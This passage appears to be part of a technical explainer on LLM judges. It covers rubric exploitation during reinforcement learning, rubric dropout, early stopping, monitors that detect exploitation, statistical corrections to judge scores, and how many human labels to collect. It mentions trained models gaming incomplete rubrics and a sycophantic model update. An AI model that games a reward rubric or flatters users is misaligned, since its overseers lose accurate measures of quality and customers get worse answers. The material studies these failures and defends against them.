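A stronger training judge makes fewer mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of the new medical credits, with no upward trend. The fall in overall quality, judged without the rubric, also shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some decline remained because a better judge still marks against the same incomplete rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, and the training judge has to mark every attempt, so a team may be able to afford the stronger judge only for occasional checks.

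Yang and colleagues tried varying the criteria instead. At each training step, their method drops a random share of the rubric and scores all the answers to a question on the criteria that remain. A trick that satisfies "well organised" then earns nothing on the steps that leave that criterion out, while an answer that is good in many ways still scores well. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8B model, first at their best and then averaged over steps 400 to 600:

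| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria from the rubric slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

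Most of these results come from single training runs. The researchers repeated only one run with half the criteria dropped, and the late medical scores were 26.2 and 23.1. That difference is as large as any medical gain they report, so only the larger science gains look convincing. They also report further gains from dropping near-duplicate criteria together. This makes sense because if two criteria reward the same thing and the program drops each independently half the time, at least one remains 75% of the time. But in the repeated case, dropping near-duplicates together scored 2.8 points higher in one pair of runs and 1.1 lower in the other. Varying the criteria also can't add one that the rubric lacks.

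### Stopping early

On these figures, stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropping criteria. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5%, while the models trained with dropout ended near 53%. But the peak is hard to identify during training. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, so it didn't show when to stop.

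A *KL penalty*, which lowers the model's reward as it moves away from its original behaviour, doesn't solve this. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score for the same distance moved, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked. On medical questions, stopping at that point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the model that the training judge scored highest. These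 losses are small, so the results don't yet show that the signal can prevent a serious decline. The signal also depends on the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits.

Comparing outputs over time can also help detect exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM agent the training logs without the reference scores and asked it to identify when the exploitation began. Its estimate was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and off by 82 steps in the other. Simpler monitors that looked at each stage of training separately found nothing in three of the runs. However, the planted features were probably easier to spot than most real exploits.

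A team that uses a stronger judge to decide when to stop training is also optimising against that judge, though only lightly. If the team picks the best of 30 saved versions, some of that version's lead will be luck, as the variance formula predicts, so the team should test it again on new questions. If the team keeps adjusting its training until the stronger judge approves, it will need another independent check.

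### Fresh human review

Collecting new human ratings on the system's latest outputs attacks the problem more directly, because the evaluator can learn about outputs that didn't exist when the team first trained it. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

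β × d × log k

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The calculation must fail when the rounds become very short. Under the same assumptions, retraining does not reduce ordinary random error, so high scores would still exaggerate the gains.

New ratings help only if the raters can see what went wrong. If customers like being flattered, each round of ratings will again train the reward model to score flattery highly. People who mark replies with the same rubric will also miss whatever it omits. The shop should therefore show reviewers replies from before and after training, in random order and without the rubric, along with the facts they need to check the replies. It can then ask which reply they would rather a customer received and why.

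## How much human labelling is still needed?

A judge can score 10,000 refund replies overnight, while the shop's staff might label 200 in a day. Those 200 labels can correct the judge's overall result because they show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. The judge's other 9,800 verdicts are useful only to the extent that they track people's verdicts, so a weak judge adds almost nothing to the 200 labels.

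### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the replies. Staff label a sample and find that the judge passes 96% of the good replies and 75% of the bad ones, which makes it about as lenient as most of the judges in the Singapore study of code feedback. If θ is the share of all replies that are good, the overall pass rate is

0.80 = 0.96 × θ + 0.75 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

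θ = (0.80 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.21 = 0.24

So only about 24% of the replies are good. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

This judge would pass 75% of the replies even if all of them were bad, so a pass rate of 80% is weak evidence of quality. The estimated share of good replies also depends heavily on the 75% figure. If the judge passed 70% of bad replies instead, the estimate would be 0.10 / 0.26, or about 38%.

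An error of five points is quite likely in a small sample. If the judge passed 75 of 100 replies that staff had labelled bad, its true pass rate on bad replies could easily be anywhere from 67% to 83%. At 80% or above, the formula would imply that none of the replies are good. With 100 good and 100 bad replies, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval for θ from 0 to about 56%. With 1,000 of each, the interval is about 14% to 34%. Both intervals assume an unlimited number of judge verdicts, so only more human labels can narrow them.

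The denominator, the pass rate on good replies minus the pass rate on bad ones, is *Youden's J*. Dividing by a J of 0.21 multiplies any error in the numerator by nearly five. A confidence interval based only on the number of replies the judge scored does not account for this amplification. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true share of good outputs, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time, as they should.

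### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating separate error rates for good and bad replies. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data in which a model's predictions supplement a small number of real measurements. For the shop it has four steps:

1. Average the judge's scores over the unlabelled replies, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.
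2. Draw a random sample of replies for people to label, and have the judge score those too.
3. For each labelled reply, subtract the judge's score from the human score, then average the differences.
4. Add that average to the result of step 1.

As a formula, with N unlabelled and n labelled replies:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ judge + (1/n) × Σ (human − judge)

The first sum runs over the unlabelled replies and the second over the labelled ones. Say the judge passes 80% of the unlabelled replies. In a labelled sample of 200, it passes 112 replies that people reject, rejects 2 that people approve, and agrees with people on the rest. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (2 − 112) / 200 = −0.55, so the estimated human approval rate is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, or 25%.

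People approved 46 of the 200 replies, so the labels alone would have given an estimate of 23%. The method raises this by two points because the judge passed 78% of the sample and 80% of the other replies, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual. Two points is too large an adjustment for such a poor judge. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the adjustment by a weight, which is larger the more closely the judge's scores follow people's. Here the best weight is about a quarter, which gives 23.5%. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from human labels alone.

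The methods can differ greatly in precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the variance of each in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table applies their formulas to two judges, each with 200 labelled replies chosen at random and unlimited verdicts. The lenient judge is the one described above, and 24% of the replies it judges are good. The accurate judge passes 90% of good replies and 10% of bad ones, and half the replies it judges are good.

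| Method | Margin of error, lenient judge | Margin of error, accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±25.7 | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.1 | ±4.4 |
| The same, with the best weight | ±5.8 | ±4.2 |

For the lenient judge, the error-rate correction is far worse than ignoring the judge. Even with the best weight, the lenient judge's verdicts are worth only about ten extra human labels, compared with more than 350 for the accurate judge.

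Lee and colleagues work out when the error-rate correction gives a more precise result than human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be at least 85% accurate, and more if most outputs are good or most are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met their condition for higher precision, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

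### What makes the correction valid

Angelopoulos and colleagues' method requires no assumptions about the quality of the judge, so the result can be valid even if the judge favours long replies or approves everything. Its validity depends on how the team collects and uses its human labels.

Above all, the labelled sample has to represent the outputs the judge is scoring, and the simplest way to ensure this is to draw it at random from those outputs. If staff label only the replies that customers complained about, they will measure the judge's errors on those replies and wrongly apply the result to all replies. Labelling more complaints would make the estimate look more certain without correcting this bias.

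The team also has to settle on the judge before using the labels for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If the shop rewrites the judge's prompt until it matches the 200 labels, the judge will look more accurate on those replies than it is on the rest. The shop needs one set of labels for improving the prompt and another for the correction.

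Both corrections also treat the human labels as the truth, so they can't fix ratings that fail to reflect what customers want.

The two methods can give different estimates when they reuse old labels. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones in both months. Last month 75% of replies were good, so it passed 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. Its errors cancelled out, so the average human-minus-judge difference was zero. This month only half the replies are good, and the judge passes 60%. Prediction-powered inference with last month's labels would add zero to that figure, giving an estimate of 60%. The error-rate correction would give (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%, which is correct.

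Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the error-rate correction when the share of good outputs may have changed, but it works only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same. If the new bad outputs are harder to recognise than the old ones, both methods will give wrong results.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels a judge can save at best. They proved that even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

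1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. They then showed that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model being tested, so the team still needs at least half as many labels as it would without a judge.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the answers. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and makes its 10 mistakes by rejecting correct ones. Half its rejections are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. A judge that passes every answer also has 90% agreement, but its verdicts save no labels.

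The proof assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the team randomly picks which outputs to label, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the scores. Dorner and colleagues extend the factor of two to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. Sampling separately from different kinds of question might save slightly more, but they found that it rarely beat a factor of two for the strongest models.

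The easiest assumption to challenge is that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task, because judging is often easier. An LLM with access to the payment record can check that a refund went through even if it couldn't handle the whole conversation itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. A shop that uses a strong model to judge a cheap assistant may save a lot of labelling, but a company testing a model more capable than any available judge probably can't.

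In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two only when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Other reductions on MMLU were often much smaller. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. These judges are old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its assumptions.

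Skipping human labelling and using a judge's raw verdicts can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 of the other 20, while model B gets the 80 right and 15 of the other 20. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, the key counts right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. A therefore scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 85.

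### Planning the number of labels

Teams often label a convenient number of outputs, check that the LLM judge agrees with the human labels well enough, and then discard the labels. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes deciding in advance how many outputs people will label and using those labels in the final estimate. An LLM rates all N outputs, people rate a random n of them, and the estimate combines both sets of ratings in much the same way as prediction-powered inference.

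The team first decides how many human labels it would want if it had no judge. If that number is n\*, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number it needs with one:

n = n\* × (1 − R²) × N / (N − n\* × R²)

R² is the squared correlation between human ratings and the ratings predicted from the LLM's. For a target of 200 labels, the formula gives:

| R² | Labels needed if the LLM rates 400 outputs | If it rates 2,000 | If it rates an unlimited number |
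|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the lenient judge above) | 195 | 191 | 190 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 (Dorner and colleagues' limit) | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |

Each additional LLM rating helps less, because the number of human labels needed can't fall below n\* × (1 − R²). A high R² is also harder to reach than it may look. In the healthcare review, the median correlation between judges and experts was 0.69, which gives an R² of about 0.48. A typical judge there would save the experts roughly half their work, even though some of its verdicts would be wrong.

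R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the shop will collect too few labels. If it plans for 0.7 and collects 65 labels with 2,000 LLM ratings, but the true value is 0.4, the result is only as precise as one from 106 human labels alone. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The paper's results are calculations rather than tests on real reviewers, and they assume that each output has a single human rating, which is treated as correct.

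A team can also label more outputs where the judge predicts human labels poorly. Kim gives an example with 500 outputs of one kind (R² of 0.8) and 500 of another (0.3). To match 200 human labels, the most efficient plan needs 33 reviews of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan puts most of the reviews where the judge is already reliable. By the same formula, spreading the reviews evenly would take about 101, only about seven more than the most efficient plan. The largest saving over an even spread in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%. A team with no good estimate of R² for each kind of output therefore loses little by sampling evenly.

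### Audits, escalation and open-ended reading

All these formulas estimate an average, but a team also needs people to correct individual mistakes and to notice new problems.

In a *random audit*, people label a random sample of outputs against the rubric. Of these uses of reviewers' time, only the random audit supplies a sound correction on its own, and it can also catch mistakes the judge made confidently. It is inefficient for finding rare faults. If one reply in 500 promises a refund to the wrong customer, an audit of 200 replies has only a 33% chance of including at least one such reply.

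With *escalation*, people review cases where the judge is unsure or several judges disagree. This is often the best way to prevent bad replies from reaching customers, because each review is more likely to change a verdict. But escalation misses mistakes that the judges make with confidence, including those that a whole panel agrees on.

Escalated cases also can't replace a random sample. Suppose the judge escalates 100 of 1,000 replies because its confidence is low. Staff review all 100 and approve 40, then review a random 45 of the other 900 and approve 36. Pooling the reviews gives 76 approvals out of 145, or 52%. But each of the 45 represents 20 replies, so the correct estimate is 40 + 36 × 20 = 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. The shop couldn't make this estimate without the 45 random reviews. Dorner and colleagues point out a related risk in letting judges abstain when their confidence is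 low. If judges abstain more often on some models' outputs than on others', dropping those cases can bias the comparison.

In *open-ended reading*, someone reads the customer's email and the reply without the rubric and writes down anything that seems wrong. This is the only way to find a missing criterion. If the rubric has no criterion for solving the customer's problem, auditors who mark its four criteria won't record that a reply fails to solve it. They and the judge can agree on every mark, and prediction-powered inference will then give a precise estimate of how many replies satisfy an incomplete rubric. Escalation has the same gap, because the judge flags uncertainty only about the questions in its prompt.

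Asking auditors for an overall verdict as well can reveal that the rubric is missing something, but someone still has to read the rejected replies to work out what. The shop can use one random sample for both the audit and the open-ended reading if reviewers comment on each reply before they see the rubric.

Reading 100 random replies gives an 87% chance of finding a problem that affects one reply in 50, but only an 18% chance for one that affects one in 500. Staff can look for rarer problems in complaints and in cases where a customer had to write again. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* recommends designing products to capture such signals from users' behaviour, and continuing to sample and label outputs after a judge is in place. Replies found through complaints and repeat messages help staff discover faults, but the shop has to leave them out when it estimates how common the faults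 are.

The evidence for open-ended reading comes more from practitioners' experience than from controlled comparisons. The GPT-4o update shows both the value and the limits of the practice, because OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that the metrics didn't show, but the company launched the update anyway.

### When to label again

Labels go out of date when they no longer describe the outputs or the standard that the team cares about. What the shop has to redo depends on what changed:

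| Change | What happens to the old labels | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge, or new prompt for the judge | They remain correct | Run the new judge on the labelled replies |
| New model or prompt for the assistant | They describe replies it may no longer write | Label a random sample of new replies |
| New users or new kinds of request | They leave out the new cases | Label a sample from the new users and report it separately |
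| New criteria | They answer an old question | Relabel the replies that the change affects |

A change of judge is the easiest change to handle, but the shop has to notice it. Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that model providers sometimes update a model without giving it a new version number. Norman and colleagues found that judges' rankings change with the benchmark, so a new judge still needs to be checked even if it has done well on another task.

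Small changes to the assistant's prompt can also matter. Commey added generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, for a task that required answers with proper citations. The number that met the requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. The 30 cases were variations on a smaller handwritten set, so the size of the drop may not apply elsewhere. Still, labels collected before the change would not have revealed the drop.

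The most tempting shortcut is to measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct its scores for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions, using the answer key in place of human labels. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of its lead:

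| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the result much worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the problem could not be detected from the interval. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (J = 0.38). Even the best method overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval just missed the true value. An unlucky sample of labelled questions may explain this, since results with a second judge erred in the same direction.

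Fiedler suggests measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates. A clear difference is a reason not to share, but finding none doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. When the shop compares its old assistant with a new one, it should therefore label a random sample of replies from each, especially if it expects the difference to be small.
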